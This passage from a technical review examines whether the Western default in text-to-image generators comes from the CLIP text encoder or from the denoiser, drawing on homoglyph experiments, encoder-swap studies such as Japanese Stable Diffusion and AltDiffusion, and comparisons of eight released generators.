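| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

If the two sets of words are equally large, d cannot exceed about 2, so most of CLIP's values are near the maximum. The words therefore separate cleanly, but d does not measure how far apart they are. If every Greek word were closer to the Greek characters by 0.01 and every Western word closer to the Latin ones by 0.01, d would be as high as if the differences were 0.5. The multilingual encoder's results are all compatible with chance, but they do not show how such encoders behave inside a generator.

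The researchers then changed the vectors directly by subtracting CLIP's vectors for Latin characters from those for Korean characters and adding the difference to the vectors of an ordinary English prompt. Stable Diffusion drew pictures with Korean features, although the prompt contained no Korean characters. The same method worked for Arabic. The results are sample images without counts, but they come from an intervention rather than just a correlation.

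Finally, they retrained the encoder to ignore five homoglyphs, without changing the denoiser. They froze one copy of CLIP's text encoder and trained a second copy to match it. For ordinary captions, the second copy learned to produce the same vectors as the frozen one. For a caption with a homoglyph, it learned to produce the vector that the frozen copy gave the all-Latin version. Each of the 500 training steps used 128 ordinary captions and 128 captions for each homoglyph. The retraining removed nearly all of the cultural effect and hardly changed image quality. The FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, rose from 17.05 to 17.22.

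### Why this is not yet evidence about the default

Struppek and colleagues call the text encoder the driving force behind the effect of homoglyphs. In one sense this has to be true, because the denoiser receives only the encoder's vectors, so any effect of replacing a letter must pass through the encoder. But the encoder could have given the Greek "o" an arbitrary vector, and the denoiser could have learned from LAION's captions that this vector goes with pictures of Greece. WEAT is the evidence against that explanation, because it detects the association in the encoder without using the denoiser.

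These results all come from prompts that contain an unusual character. Struppek and colleagues compare a homoglyph to an adjective that adds a culture, so a prompt with a Greek "o" is much like one that names a country. Their experiments show that CLIP's vectors carry cultural signals and that the denoiser responds to them. They do not show that the vector for plain "a house" carries an American signal, or that the generator would draw fewer American houses without one. The paper mentions a Western default but cites earlier research for it and does not test it.

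The retraining does not test it either. It taught the encoder to treat a prompt with a homoglyph as plain English, so it restored whatever the generator draws for plain English, including any Western default.

WEAT may bear on the question because English prompts are written in Latin letters. If CLIP associates those letters with Western words, every English prompt may contain a weak Western signal. But d combines the associations of both scripts, so it would be just as high if Greek letters were close to Greek words and Latin letters had no cultural association. Measuring the Latin letters separately would distinguish these cases and would need no new images.

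One of the paper's observations suggests that the encoder isn't the whole explanation, even for homoglyphs. The letter "ọ", which occurs in Vietnamese and in an alphabet for African languages, made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African. The paper says both generators use CLIP's text encoder, so the difference may come from what their other networks learned. The two systems may also use different versions of CLIP.

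### An audit of all three parts

*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) begins by auditing LAION, CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for gender bias. The paper is best known for Fair Diffusion, a method of steering a trained generator toward a chosen mix of people.

The LAION sample contained 1.83 million pictures of people in more than 150 occupations, and a face classifier labeled the people as women or men. The Stable Diffusion sample contained 250 generated pictures per occupation. The generated pictures had a larger gender imbalance than LAION's for 56% of the occupations and a smaller one for 22%. For the other 22%, the two imbalances were within four percentage points of each other.

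These percentages are uncertain. With 250 pictures, sampling error can move a share near 50% by about six points, and the categories differ by only four. The researchers also chose the LAION pictures by their CLIP similarity to "A photo of the face of a [occupation]", so any bias in CLIP affects which pictures they counted as training data. Seshadri and colleagues found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion disappears when the training captions resemble the prompts.

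The audit tested CLIP with a version of WEAT for images. CLIP's vectors placed pictures of men closer to pictures of science and pictures of women closer to pictures of the arts, with an effect size of 0.63 and a p-value of 0.003. For engineering and caregiving, the effect size was 0.57. But these vectors come from CLIP's image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's training pulls matching texts and images together, so the text encoder probably has a similar bias, but the audit did not measure it.

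The paper is inconsistent about what caused the change in bias. Its main text says the change is difficult to attribute to one component because the data, the training objective and CLIP all interact, but an appendix names CLIP as a source of the shift between LAION and the generated images. The audit supports the main text's more cautious statement, since finding bias in three places does not show how it passed between them.

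### LightFair and the claim of amplification

*LightFair* (2025) makes the strongest claim about how bias moves from the encoder to the denoiser. It studies Stable Diffusion, with gender in occupations as its main example, and bases its argument on three measures. In the formulas, t is the text vector for a neutral prompt such as "Photo portrait of a doctor", and i is the average CLIP image vector of the pictures generated from that prompt. The subscripts m and f mean that "male" or "female" was added to the prompt, and s is the cosine distance.

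D(text–image) = | s(t, i_m) − s(t, i_f) |

D(text) = | s(t, t_m) − s(t, t_f) |

D(image) = | s(i, i_m) − s(i, i_f) |

The researchers calculated the text–image measure for 80 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each. Occupations whose text vectors lay much closer to one gender's pictures also had a stronger gender imbalance in their output. The sample is far larger than the four occupations in *FAIRT2V*, but the denoiser also affected the distances, because Stable Diffusion generated the male and female pictures used to measure them.

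They based the claim about amplification on a comparison of D(text) and D(image) for six occupations. D(image) was larger, so they concluded that the encoder introduces bias and the denoiser amplifies it. The formulas use absolute values, which remove the direction of the lean, so an occupation whose text leaned female and whose pictures leaned male would count as biased at both stages.

The paper then fine-tunes the text encoder so that each neutral vector is equally far from the average male and the average female picture. A theorem is meant to justify this by showing that equal distances are equivalent to equal frequencies of male and female pictures. A denoiser that perfectly reproduced unbalanced data would break that equivalence, so the theorem's assumptions must rule out such a denoiser. To protect image quality, the generator uses the original encoder for roughly the first quarter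 of denoising and the fine-tuned one afterward.

| Generator | Attribute | Imbalance before | Imbalance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Race | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gender | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Race | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The table gives results for a fixed prompt template. For 30 more varied prompts from LAION's captions, gender imbalance in version 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48.

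These results show that changing the encoder can make the pictures more balanced, but not that the encoder caused the imbalance. Suppose the vector for "doctor" lay exactly between "male doctor" and "female doctor", and the denoiser drew 80% men because 80% of its training pictures of doctors showed men. Moving the vector toward "female doctor" would still reduce the share of men, but by compensating for a bias the denoiser had learned. This could explain the results in *LightFair* because its method uses the generator's own pictures to set the target distances.

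### Can text and image distances be compared?

The claim that the denoiser amplifies bias assumes that a given difference between two texts means the same as an equal difference between two sets of pictures. Wu and colleagues measured similarities at both stages, so their results can be used to check this assumption. For the pictures, they used vectors from both CLIP and DINO, an image network that has no text encoder. The table adds two measures of the lean. The gap is the difference between the two similarities, as in *LightFair*. The ratio is the neutral–feminine distance divided by the neutral–masculine distance, where distance is 1 minus similarity.

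| Generator | Vectors | Neutral–masculine | Neutral–feminine | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | Text | 0.931 | 0.909 | 0.022 | 1.32 |
| SD 1.4 | Images, CLIP | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.014 | 1.07 |
| SD 1.4 | Images, DINO | 0.576 | 0.543 | 0.033 | 1.08 |
| SD 2.0 | Text | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 1.11 |
| SD 2.0 | Images, CLIP | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.020 | 1.11 |
| SD 2.0 | Images, DINO | 0.581 | 0.545 | 0.036 | 1.09 |

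Whether the denoiser appears to amplify, preserve or weaken the lean depends on the measure and the image network. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the gap is ten times as large for CLIP's image vectors as for the text vectors, which suggests strong amplification, but the ratio is the same for both, which suggests none. In version 1.4, the gap shrinks or grows from text to image depending on the image network, while the ratio falls with either network.

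Text similarities are high here because the prompts differ by only one word, while image similarities are lower because pictures differ in many other ways. *LightFair* averages the image vectors before comparing them. This removes much of the variation between pictures, so its image distances depend on how many pictures are in each average.

Comparing two encoders has the same problem. The text gap fell from 0.022 in version 1.4 to 0.002 in version 2.0, which has a different CLIP encoder, but the image gaps did not shrink. The encoder's bias may have little influence on the images. Or the newer encoder may place all similar prompts closer together, and version 2.0's denoiser may have learned to respond to smaller differences.

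Comparisons within one space are safer because they don't need a common scale for text and images. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, generated 50 pictures for each prompt. To compare two prompts, they used CLIP's image vectors to measure the similarity of all 2,500 pairs of pictures, then averaged the results. Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of light-skinned Western men. Ghosh and Caliskan also checked the pictures by eye. Comparing the Western share of the output with that of the training data also avoids the need for a common scale.

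### From a probe to an intervention

A probe can show that the encoder's vectors lean Western and how the lean varies between nouns, templates and encoders. Whether the lean affects the pictures depends on how the denoiser has adapted to the encoder, which the probe doesn't measure.

Correlating the lean in the text encoder's vectors with the generator's output helps only a little in finding the source, because a probe of the denoiser can produce the same kind of correlation. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) measured the cosine similarity between gender-neutral portrait descriptions and prompts for a man or a woman in the narrowest layer of the denoiser, a U-Net. Descriptions that were closer to "woman" in that layer also produced more pictures of women.

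Nouns for which the encoder and the data disagree would be more informative. Among the wedding dress captions in Re-LAION that name an identifiable place, Asia has as large a share as Europe. If CLIP placed "wedding dress" much closer to European versions of the phrase than to Asian ones, and the generator drew mostly European dresses, the pictures would match the encoder rather than those captions. With a few hundred nouns, a researcher could test whether the encoder's lean predicts the Western share of the pictures among nouns with similar training data. An inaccurate count of the training pictures would make the test overstate the encoder's influence, because the lean would also pick up the effect of whatever the count had missed.

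To settle the matter, a researcher would have to change the vectors while keeping the denoiser the same. They could shift the vectors for "a house" until they were equally similar to the Western and the other versions, generate pictures from the same seeds, and have people count the Western ones. If the share fell from 90% to 60%, the position of the vectors would account for part of the default in that generator. If it stayed at 90%, the denoiser would be drawing Western houses even though its input had no measurable lean. Shifting the vectors by the same distance in random directions would show how much of the change came from giving the denoiser unfamiliar vectors. The shift should also be only as large as needed to remove the lean, because the experiment with Korean characters suggests that a strong enough cultural direction will change the pictures regardless of what caused the default.

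## Swapping the encoder while keeping the denoiser

An encoder swap replaces the text encoder of a trained generator and leaves the denoiser unchanged. If the generator then draws fewer Western houses, the drop, W(e, d) − W(e′, d), is the encoder's effect in the running model. But a denoiser cannot use the vectors of an encoder it wasn't trained with, so researchers first have to align the two, and this step can add a cultural bias or preserve an existing one.

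### Why a new encoder does not fit

Text encoders often differ in the length of the vectors they produce. Stable Diffusion 2.1's denoiser takes 1,024 numbers for each position in the prompt, so an encoder that produces more or fewer needs an extra layer to convert its output.

A replacement encoder needs more than vectors of the right length, because the denoiser's key and value matrices apply a learned weight to each position in the vector. Suppose someone shuffled the 1,024 numbers in every text vector, using the same new order each time. The vectors would contain the same information, and the similarity an embedding probe measures between "house" and "American house" would not change, but the pictures would have little to do with the prompt. Two encoders trained separately differ at least as much as this. *PEA-Diffusion* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives this mismatch as the reason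 a Chinese CLIP cannot simply replace the English one in Stable Diffusion.

A new language usually needs a new tokenizer as well. CLIP's tokenizer breaks the Japanese for "salary man, oil painting" into 12 meaningless fragments. The tokenizer rinna built for Japanese Stable Diffusion splits the same phrase into five tokens, including the whole word for "salary man".

### Three ways of fitting them together

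One remedy is to freeze the denoiser and train the new encoder to reduce the error in the denoiser's noise estimates. The encoder learns to produce the vectors that best help this particular denoiser estimate the noise in the new pictures.

Training a new encoder to work with the old denoiser can mislead in either direction. The denoiser responds best to vectors like the ones CLIP gave it, so the new encoder may settle on similar vectors and produce similar pictures. But if most of the new training pictures show Japanese houses, the training error will be smallest when the vector for plain "house" works like CLIP's vector for "Japanese house". The generator would then draw fewer Western houses even if CLIP had contributed nothing to the default.

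Another remedy is distillation, in which the new encoder learns to imitate the old one. Both encoders receive the same sentence, often in two languages, and training reduces the difference between their vectors. This needs no pictures, but the new encoder also copies any Western lean in the old one. A perfect copy would produce identical pictures from the same seed, whatever had caused the default. So if the Western share stays at 90% after such a swap, the encoder could still be the source.

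Researchers can also freeze the new encoder and retrain the cross-attention layers, especially the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. The retrained matrices can undo the shuffling in the example above. However, they belong to the denoiser and learn from the training pictures what should appear when the prompt contains "wedding". If those pictures differ from the original ones, the researcher has changed part of the denoiser's training data as well as the encoder.

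A sham swap would help separate the encoder's effect from the effect of the fitting. The researcher would put the old encoder through the same procedure, with the same pictures and number of steps, and use the resulting generator as the baseline. *i1* (2026), which compares text encoders within one open training recipe, illustrates the need for this baseline. It found that the benefit of combining two encoders may come largely from the additional adapters, the small networks that connect encoders to the denoiser, rather than from the variety of the encoders' text vectors.

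Swapping the encoder replaces the vectors for the empty prompt as well as those for "a house". The empty-prompt vectors affect every guided picture, so the experiment needs a control for them. If the denoiser has not changed, a researcher can test the two changes separately by combining the new encoder's vectors for "a house" with the old encoder's empty-prompt vectors.

### Japanese Stable Diffusion

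Japanese Stable Diffusion is the cleanest published case because one of its two training stages changed only the encoder. Makoto Shing and Kei Sawada built it at rinna in September 2022. They wanted a generator that could handle Japanese proper nouns, onomatopoeia and words adapted from English. Their example of an adapted word was "salary man", which calls to mind a man in a suit but means something more specific than "businessman".

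The Japanese-captioned images that rinna used for training included the Japanese part of LAION-5B. To filter them, rinna used its own model to score how well each image fit its caption, then removed the low-scoring pairs. According to rinna's *Japanese Stable Diffusion Model Card*, the first stage kept the denoiser fixed and trained the new encoder from scratch to map Japanese captions onto inputs the denoiser could already use. The second stage trained the two jointly to make the pictures look more Japanese.

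The salaryman's face was Western after the first stage and Japanese after the second. rinna attributes the Western face to the denoiser, which the first stage left unchanged. The design partly supports this explanation because the encoder started from scratch and did not learn by imitating CLIP, so it had no direct way to copy CLIP's associations with "businessman".

This explanation is incomplete, because the first stage of training should have favored Japanese faces. Most of the salarymen in pictures with Japanese captions are presumably Japanese. The frozen denoiser could also draw East Asian people, as Struppek and colleagues showed by shifting its text vectors in a Korean direction. The encoder could therefore have reduced its error by giving "salary man" a vector with the same effect as "Japanese businessman". Perhaps the training was too short to find such a vector, or a more accurate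 face reduced the error too little to matter. In either case, the Western face would reflect both how the encoder was trained and what the denoiser drew by default.

The second stage does not settle this, because it also gave the encoder more training. A better comparison would be to keep training the encoder alone for as long as the joint stage lasted. If the faces stayed Western, the evidence that the denoiser causes the default would be much stronger.

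rinna published illustrative images and no counts. Suppose that 60% of the faces were Western after the first stage and 40% after the second, with the rest Japanese. Drawing one picture from each stage at random would still produce the published contrast, a Western face followed by a Japanese one, 36% of the time. The prompt may matter as well, since oil painting has a mostly European history and could have pulled the face in that direction.

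Two publicly downloadable models from the Chinese research group IDEA-CCNL offer a similar pair of stages. For *Taiyi-Stable-Diffusion-1B-Chinese-v0.1*, the group trained only the text encoder, a Chinese CLIP, and froze the rest of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training set was 20 million image-text pairs from two Chinese collections, selected by the CLIP similarity between image and text. For the bilingual *Taiyi Stable Diffusion 1B Chinese EN v0.1*, the group drew on the same collections but added a second stage in which it trained the encoder and the denoiser together.

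A researcher could prompt both models with the Chinese for "a house" and "a wedding", using the same seeds, and have people label the results. The comparison would be imperfect because the first model's encoder received about 3,200 GPU hours of training, while the bilingual model's received 640 before the joint stage began. But it would provide hundreds of pictures as evidence instead of a single example of a salaryman.

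### What a frozen denoiser can draw

*PEA-Diffusion* is evidence that a frozen, Western-trained denoiser can produce non-Western pictures. Ma and colleagues put a small adapter between a Chinese CLIP and the denoiser of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained only the adapter, which had 6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total.

The adapter learned mainly from a comparison between two copies of the denoiser. One received an English caption through the original encoder, and the other received the Chinese translation through the new encoder and the adapter. The adapter was trained to make the second copy's internal activity and final noise estimate match the first's. For captions about Chinese culture, where a translation could mislead, it learned from the pictures instead.

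The researchers then tested 200 prompts about Chinese food, buildings, clothing and similar subjects, and more than ten annotators judged the pictures. The success rate rose from 26% for the original generator with translated prompts to 50% with the new encoder and adapter. The average score for matching the prompt rose from 1.30 to 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. The denoiser must already have been able to draw much of this content, since its parameters were the same in both conditions.

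These prompts specified Chinese subjects, so the results concern what the denoiser can draw, not what it draws by default. A generator may draw an accurate Chinese dish on request and still show an American table when the prompt is just "dinner".

The paper also compares encoders with the denoiser fixed. The scores below measure the similarity between the pictures and the culture-specific Chinese prompts.

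| Encoder | Training of the adapter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original English encoder | None; translated prompts | 0.2382 |
| Multilingual CLIP | English captions only | 0.2407 |
| Chinese CLIP | Captions translated into Chinese | 0.2460 |
| Chinese CLIP | Translated captions and pairs about Chinese culture | 0.2610 |

A captioning program wrote the third row's captions in English before they were translated, and Ma and colleagues found no Chinese cultural content in a sample of 500. They conclude from the higher score that the encoder is a major factor in cultural understanding. But switching from the multilingual to the Chinese encoder raised the score by only 0.0053, while adding the cultural pairs raised it by 0.0150. The scoring is also circular, because a Chinese CLIP judged pictures that a Chinese CLIP had helped to generate.

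How the adapter was fitted mattered much more than which of those two encoders was used. With the ordinary denoising objective alone, the adapter for the Chinese CLIP scored 0.1901, well below the score for translated prompts. Imitating the old encoder's vectors raised the score to 0.2287, and matching the denoiser's activity raised it to 0.2610. A researcher who compared two encoders without fitting them equally well could mistake a poor fit for a cultural bias. The same problem could affect the first-stage salaryman, since a poorly fitted encoder might convey "businessman" but lose the detail that makes him Japanese.

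### AltDiffusion

In *AltDiffusion*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined distillation with retraining of the denoiser to make a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 18 languages. Their encoder started as XLM-R, a multilingual language model. OpenCLIP is the open version of CLIP used in Stable Diffusion 2. They gave XLM-R sentences in those languages and trained it to match its summary vectors to the ones OpenCLIP produced for the same sentences in English.

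They then froze the new encoder and trained the denoiser in two stages. The first changed only the key and value matrices, using LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs and 1.8 billion pairs in the other languages. The second changed the whole denoiser, using pictures with high aesthetics scores. The two stages took about 19 days on 64 GPUs. The finished model therefore has a new encoder, new cross-attention matrices and a denoiser trained on a much more multilingual set of captions.

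To test it, the researchers wrote 50 prompts per language about paintings, literature, festivals, food, clothing and landmarks. AltDiffusion received the original prompts, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 received machine translations into English. People familiar with each culture then rated the pictures from 1 to 5 for cultural consistency. The table gives the results for six of the 17 languages other than English.

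| Language | AltDiffusion | Stable Diffusion, translated prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.51 | 3.30 | 1.21 |
| Chinese | 4.13 | 3.36 | 0.77 |
| Thai | 4.03 | 3.38 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 3.26 | 2.87 | 0.39 |
| Hindi | 4.82 | 4.78 | 0.04 |
| French | 4.66 | 4.65 | 0.00 |

AltDiffusion scored higher in every language, but the median difference was only 0.12 points. Poor translation probably accounts for some of the larger gaps. In one Chinese example, the prompt was a line of poetry, and Stable Diffusion turned the translation into a realistic picture. The comparison also doesn't include a generator with the new encoder and the old denoiser, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings which change helped.

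One set of sample images bears more directly on the Western default. Ye and colleagues generated "boy portrait with sunglasses" in several languages from the same seed. The English prompt produced a boy who looked European or American, and the Chinese prompt produced one who looked Asian. The prompt named no country, so its language seems to have had the same effect as naming one.

An exact copy of OpenCLIP could not have produced this result. It would have given both prompts the same vectors, and the same vectors with the same seed lead to the same picture. Some difference between the languages must therefore have survived distillation. This is plausible, because the training matched only the summary vector, and the vectors at other positions could still differ. The denoiser also had to connect that difference with faces, and it could have learned the connection from pictures with Chinese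 and English captions. If so, the boy's appearance depended on the encoder and the data together. (Other researchers have since used AltDiffusion to look for neurons that respond to culture.)

### Alignment as translation

In *Bridge Diffusion Model*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning a new encoder with the old one is "another form of 'translation'". If a Chinese encoder learns to map the Chinese word for "house" to CLIP's vector for "house", the denoiser receives the same input as it would for a translated prompt, so the generator's bias remains even though users can write in Chinese.

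The argument is sound for an exact alignment. Such a swap is uninformative because the Western pictures could come from the denoiser or from a bias in CLIP's vectors that the new encoder has copied, and the swap preserves both. AltDiffusion's portraits show that real alignments can be looser. A looser alignment allows cultural differences, but a researcher then has to find out whether they came from the new encoder's earlier training or from fitting it to CLIP.

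Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company 360, kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen and added a second network, or branch, beside it. The branch began as a copy of the denoiser and took its text vectors from a Chinese CLIP. They trained it on about a billion image-text pairs, most of them Chinese, for two months on 80 GPUs. The branch's output changes the frozen denoiser's activations during image generation. During training, they gave the English encoder an empty prompt, because English captions had such a strong effect that the branch failed to learn.

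Liu and colleagues used a language model to write 25 general prompts about people, traditional architecture, food and festivals, and generated 750 pictures. They attached the branch to Realistic Vision 5.1, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and compared the combination with Realistic Vision alone. The scores are CLIP similarities to the words "Chinese" and "Caucasian". The last column gives the change in the Chinese score minus the change in the Caucasian score.

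| Subject | English model: Chinese | English model: Caucasian | With branch: Chinese | With branch: Caucasian | Shift toward Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.86 | 23.24 | 23.48 | 22.05 | 1.81 |
| Architecture | 26.19 | 28.08 | 28.59 | 27.81 | 2.67 |
| Food | 23.65 | 24.81 | 24.77 | 24.02 | 1.91 |
| Festivals | 19.20 | 24.03 | 23.75 | 20.77 | 7.81 |

The English model scored higher for "Caucasian" on all four subjects, and the model with the branch scored higher for "Chinese". Comparing each word's score between the models is more informative than comparing the two words' scores within a model, because CLIP might score one word higher in general. "Caucasian" is also a strange description of a building or a meal. Human labels would be more convincing, because CLIP's scores poorly matched the judgments of people in the countries concerned.

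The branch is itself a large image network trained on a billion pictures, so adding it in effect added a second denoiser with its own data. The results therefore do not isolate the encoder's effect, even though the original denoiser stayed frozen. Like *PEA-Diffusion*, they do show that a frozen denoiser can produce Chinese content when something steers it there.

In another test, Liu and colleagues raised the branch's weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, keeping the seed fixed. The Chinese prompt described a computer mouse on a table, but its English translation was only "mouse on table". The picture changed gradually from an animal to a computer mouse. Running the same series for "a house" could show whether the share of Western houses falls steadily or drops suddenly at some weight.

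### Swaps in newer generators

*CTA-Flux* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to FLUX.1-dev. The researchers added Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can also process images, as a Chinese text encoder, and trained new key and value layers for its vectors while keeping the original parameters frozen. At first, an extra objective pulled the Chinese vectors toward those of FLUX's English encoder, T5. The researchers relaxed this objective once the vectors were close, to preserve the differences between the languages. A second stage used only Chinese data, including pictures of holidays, food and traditional clothing.

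They also tested culturally neutral prompts and measured CLIP similarity to "Chinese" and "Caucasian". They report a stronger inclination toward Chinese culture, but their figures for people and architecture do not support this.

| Subject | Generator | Chinese | Caucasian | Chinese minus Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | FLUX.1-dev | 2.00 | 4.18 | −2.18 |
| People | CTA-Flux | 2.34 | 5.22 | −2.88 |
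| Architecture | FLUX.1-dev | 3.67 | 5.83 | −2.16 |
| Architecture | CTA-Flux | 3.15 | 5.32 | −2.17 |

For people, similarity to "Chinese" rose by 0.34, but similarity to "Caucasian" rose by 1.04. For architecture, the difference between the two scores hardly changed. At face value, the Western lean persisted despite a Chinese encoder and a training set of about a billion pairs, 60% of them Chinese. The first stage's training pictures included some generated by FLUX.1-dev, which could have passed on its default. The extra objective may also have kept the new vectors too close to the old ones. CLIP is also a weak measure of culture, so these scores may be misleading, as may the more favourable ones for Bridge Diffusion Model.

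*X2I* (2025) replaced FLUX.1's text encoders with a multimodal language model, using distillation on the denoiser's attention layers. The new encoder then worked with three variants of FLUX.1 without retraining, so a researcher could use it to repeat one swap across several denoisers. The weakness is that it was again trained to reproduce the old system's behaviour.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, avoided the fitting problem by training a new denoiser for every encoder. This is the other meaning of "only the encoder", in which the denoiser learns with e′ from the start. They trained 27 generators with 12 text encoders, including CLIP, T5 and several large language models, and used the same U-Net design, 46 million LAION pictures and training recipe for each. Training one generator took about seven days on 32 GPUs,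 so all 27 took roughly 145,000 GPU hours, close to the estimate for Stable Diffusion v1.

The researchers scored how well the pictures followed complicated prompts, not which culture they showed. On a scale from 0 to 1, CLIP scored 0.622 and T5 scored 0.741 with the last layer's vectors. The researchers also found that the guidance scale might affect the score more than the encoder did, so they fixed it at 7.0 for every generator.

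Running neutral prompts through generators like these would be the most direct test yet of the encoder's effect on the Western default. Wang and colleagues had a language model expand each test prompt, which could add cultural details to "a house", so a researcher would have to use the short prompts instead. It would also be wise to compare the generators at several guidance scales, because strong guidance can hide a difference between encoders.

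### The two-by-two calculation

Swapping only the encoder gives one of the comparisons needed for a full answer. A complete design has four generators, pairing each encoder, old and new, with each denoiser, old and new. The new denoiser is trained on geographically more even data. The Western shares in this table are invented.

| | Old denoiser | New denoiser | Effect of the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
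| Old encoder | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| New encoder | 84% | 30% | 54 points |
| Effect of the encoder | 6 points | 20 points | |

Changing both parts lowers the Western share by 60 percentage points. If the researcher changes the encoder first, it accounts for 6 of those points and the denoiser for the other 54. If the denoiser changes first, it accounts for 40 and the encoder for 20. Averaging over the two orders gives

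encoder: (6 + 20) / 2 = 13 points

denoiser: (40 + 54) / 2 = 47 points

The averages divide the default's 60 points between the two parts, but 14 of those points appear only when both parts change. Averaging assigns half of the 14 to each part, a convention known in game theory as the Shapley value. The pictures give no reason to prefer an equal split to any other.

The order matters because the encoder and the denoiser each limit the other's effect on the image. If nearly all the houses in the old denoiser's training pictures were Western, it will draw Western houses for almost any vector near "house", so moving the vector changes little. A denoiser trained on more varied pictures may draw an American house for one vector and a Ghanaian house for another close by, so the encoder's output has more influence on the image.

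Part of the difference also comes from measuring in percentage points instead of odds. At 90%, the odds of a Western picture are 9 to 1. The new encoder divides the odds by 1.7 with the old denoiser and by 2.3 with the new one. That factor is only about a third larger with the new denoiser, while the effect in percentage points is more than three times as large.

The encoder's share of the total is therefore 10% if it changes first, 33% if it changes second, and 22% if the two orders are averaged. Only the first two figures correspond to decisions a developer might make. A developer who replaces only the encoder should expect a drop of 6 points. One who has already decided to retrain the denoiser would get a further drop of 20 points by replacing the encoder as well.

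With 240 pictures from each generator, a drop from 90% to 84% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so it can barely be distinguished from no drop. About 500 pictures from each would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The measured effect also depends on how the new encoder is fitted to the old denoiser. If the new encoder imitated the old one perfectly, the figure would be 90% instead of 84%, and the encoder's measured effect with the old denoiser would be zero by construction.

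Japanese Stable Diffusion covers three of the four combinations of encoder and denoiser, but each has only a single published picture rather than a percentage. The missing generator would combine the original CLIP encoder with a denoiser trained on the Japanese pictures. A developer could build it by translating the Japanese captions into English and fine-tuning the denoiser on the pictures with those captions while keeping CLIP frozen.

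## Comparing models built with different encoders

Researchers can compare generators that companies have already released with different text encoders, which takes fewer resources than swapping an encoder. They give each generator the same neutral prompt and check whether the Western default appears only in those built on CLIP.

The test is weak because these generators also differ in their denoisers, training pictures, captions and later tuning. In the notation W(e, d), both e and d differ between generators. If a generator without CLIP's text encoder shows the default, then the default does not require that encoder. But the comparison cannot show how much the encoder contributes to the default in a generator that uses it.

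### Eight generators and their encoders

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested four Western and four Chinese generators. With each generator, they made 1,000 faces for a neutral prompt about a person and 1,000 for each of six emotions, 56,000 faces in all. The FairFace classifier sorted the faces into White, Black, Asian (East and Southeast Asian) and Others (Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern). The study covers only people, not houses or weddings.

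To check the FairFace classifier, the researchers generated faces from prompts that stated a race. FairFace's labels matched the prompt for 88% of the faces. It almost never confused Asian and White faces, but it often confused White faces with Others. Labels from DeepFace, which Balestri used to produce the figures for Gemini and GPT Image, matched the prompt for 80%.

Four of the generators have a CLIP text encoder. Proteus descends from SDXL, which *oboro* (2025), a paper introducing another image generator, lists as using CLIP. The same paper lists Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 as combining CLIP with T5. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) includes Hunyuan-DiT among the generators based on CLIP. The other four use language models instead.

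Wei and colleagues plot each generator's White share without printing the number, but the total variation distance they report between each generator's faces and the world's population limits how large that share can be. This distance equals the sum of the excess shares of all the over-represented groups. White people make up about 11% of the world in their reference data, so FLUX.1 schnell, with a distance of 0.24, cannot have drawn more than about 35% White faces. Hunyuan's ceiling in the table comes from its reported Asian share of about 90%.

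| Generator | Origin | Text encoder | CLIP text encoder? | White share, at most | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | Western | CLIP and T5 | Yes | 35% | 8.8% |
| Proteus 0.3 | Western | Two CLIP encoders | Yes | 92% | 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Yes | 34% | 13.9% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | Gemma-2 | No | 83% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | Bilingual CLIP and multilingual T5 | Yes | 10% | 0.1% |
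| Qwen-Image | Chinese | Qwen2.5-VL | No | 34% | 20.1% |
| Kolors | Chinese | ChatGLM3 | No | 85% | 0.3% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | umT5, a multilingual T5 | No | 50% | 20.0% |

The ceilings average 53%, and the true average across the eight generators was 49%, so most of the true shares must be close to their ceilings. Proteus, SANA and Kolors drew more than 80% White faces. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 together averaged between 31% and 38%, about three times the world share but well below half.

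SANA and Kolors show that a model can have a strongly White default without a CLIP text encoder. CLIP may still have influenced them through their training data, since developers can use it to select pictures, as LAION did. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Hunyuan show that a model with a CLIP text encoder does not necessarily produce a White majority.

The generators without CLIP produced whiter outputs on average, at 55% to 63% compared with 35% to 43% for those with it. This is weak evidence about CLIP's effect, because 28 of the 70 ways to divide the eight generators into two groups of four give a gap between the average ceilings at least as large as this one.

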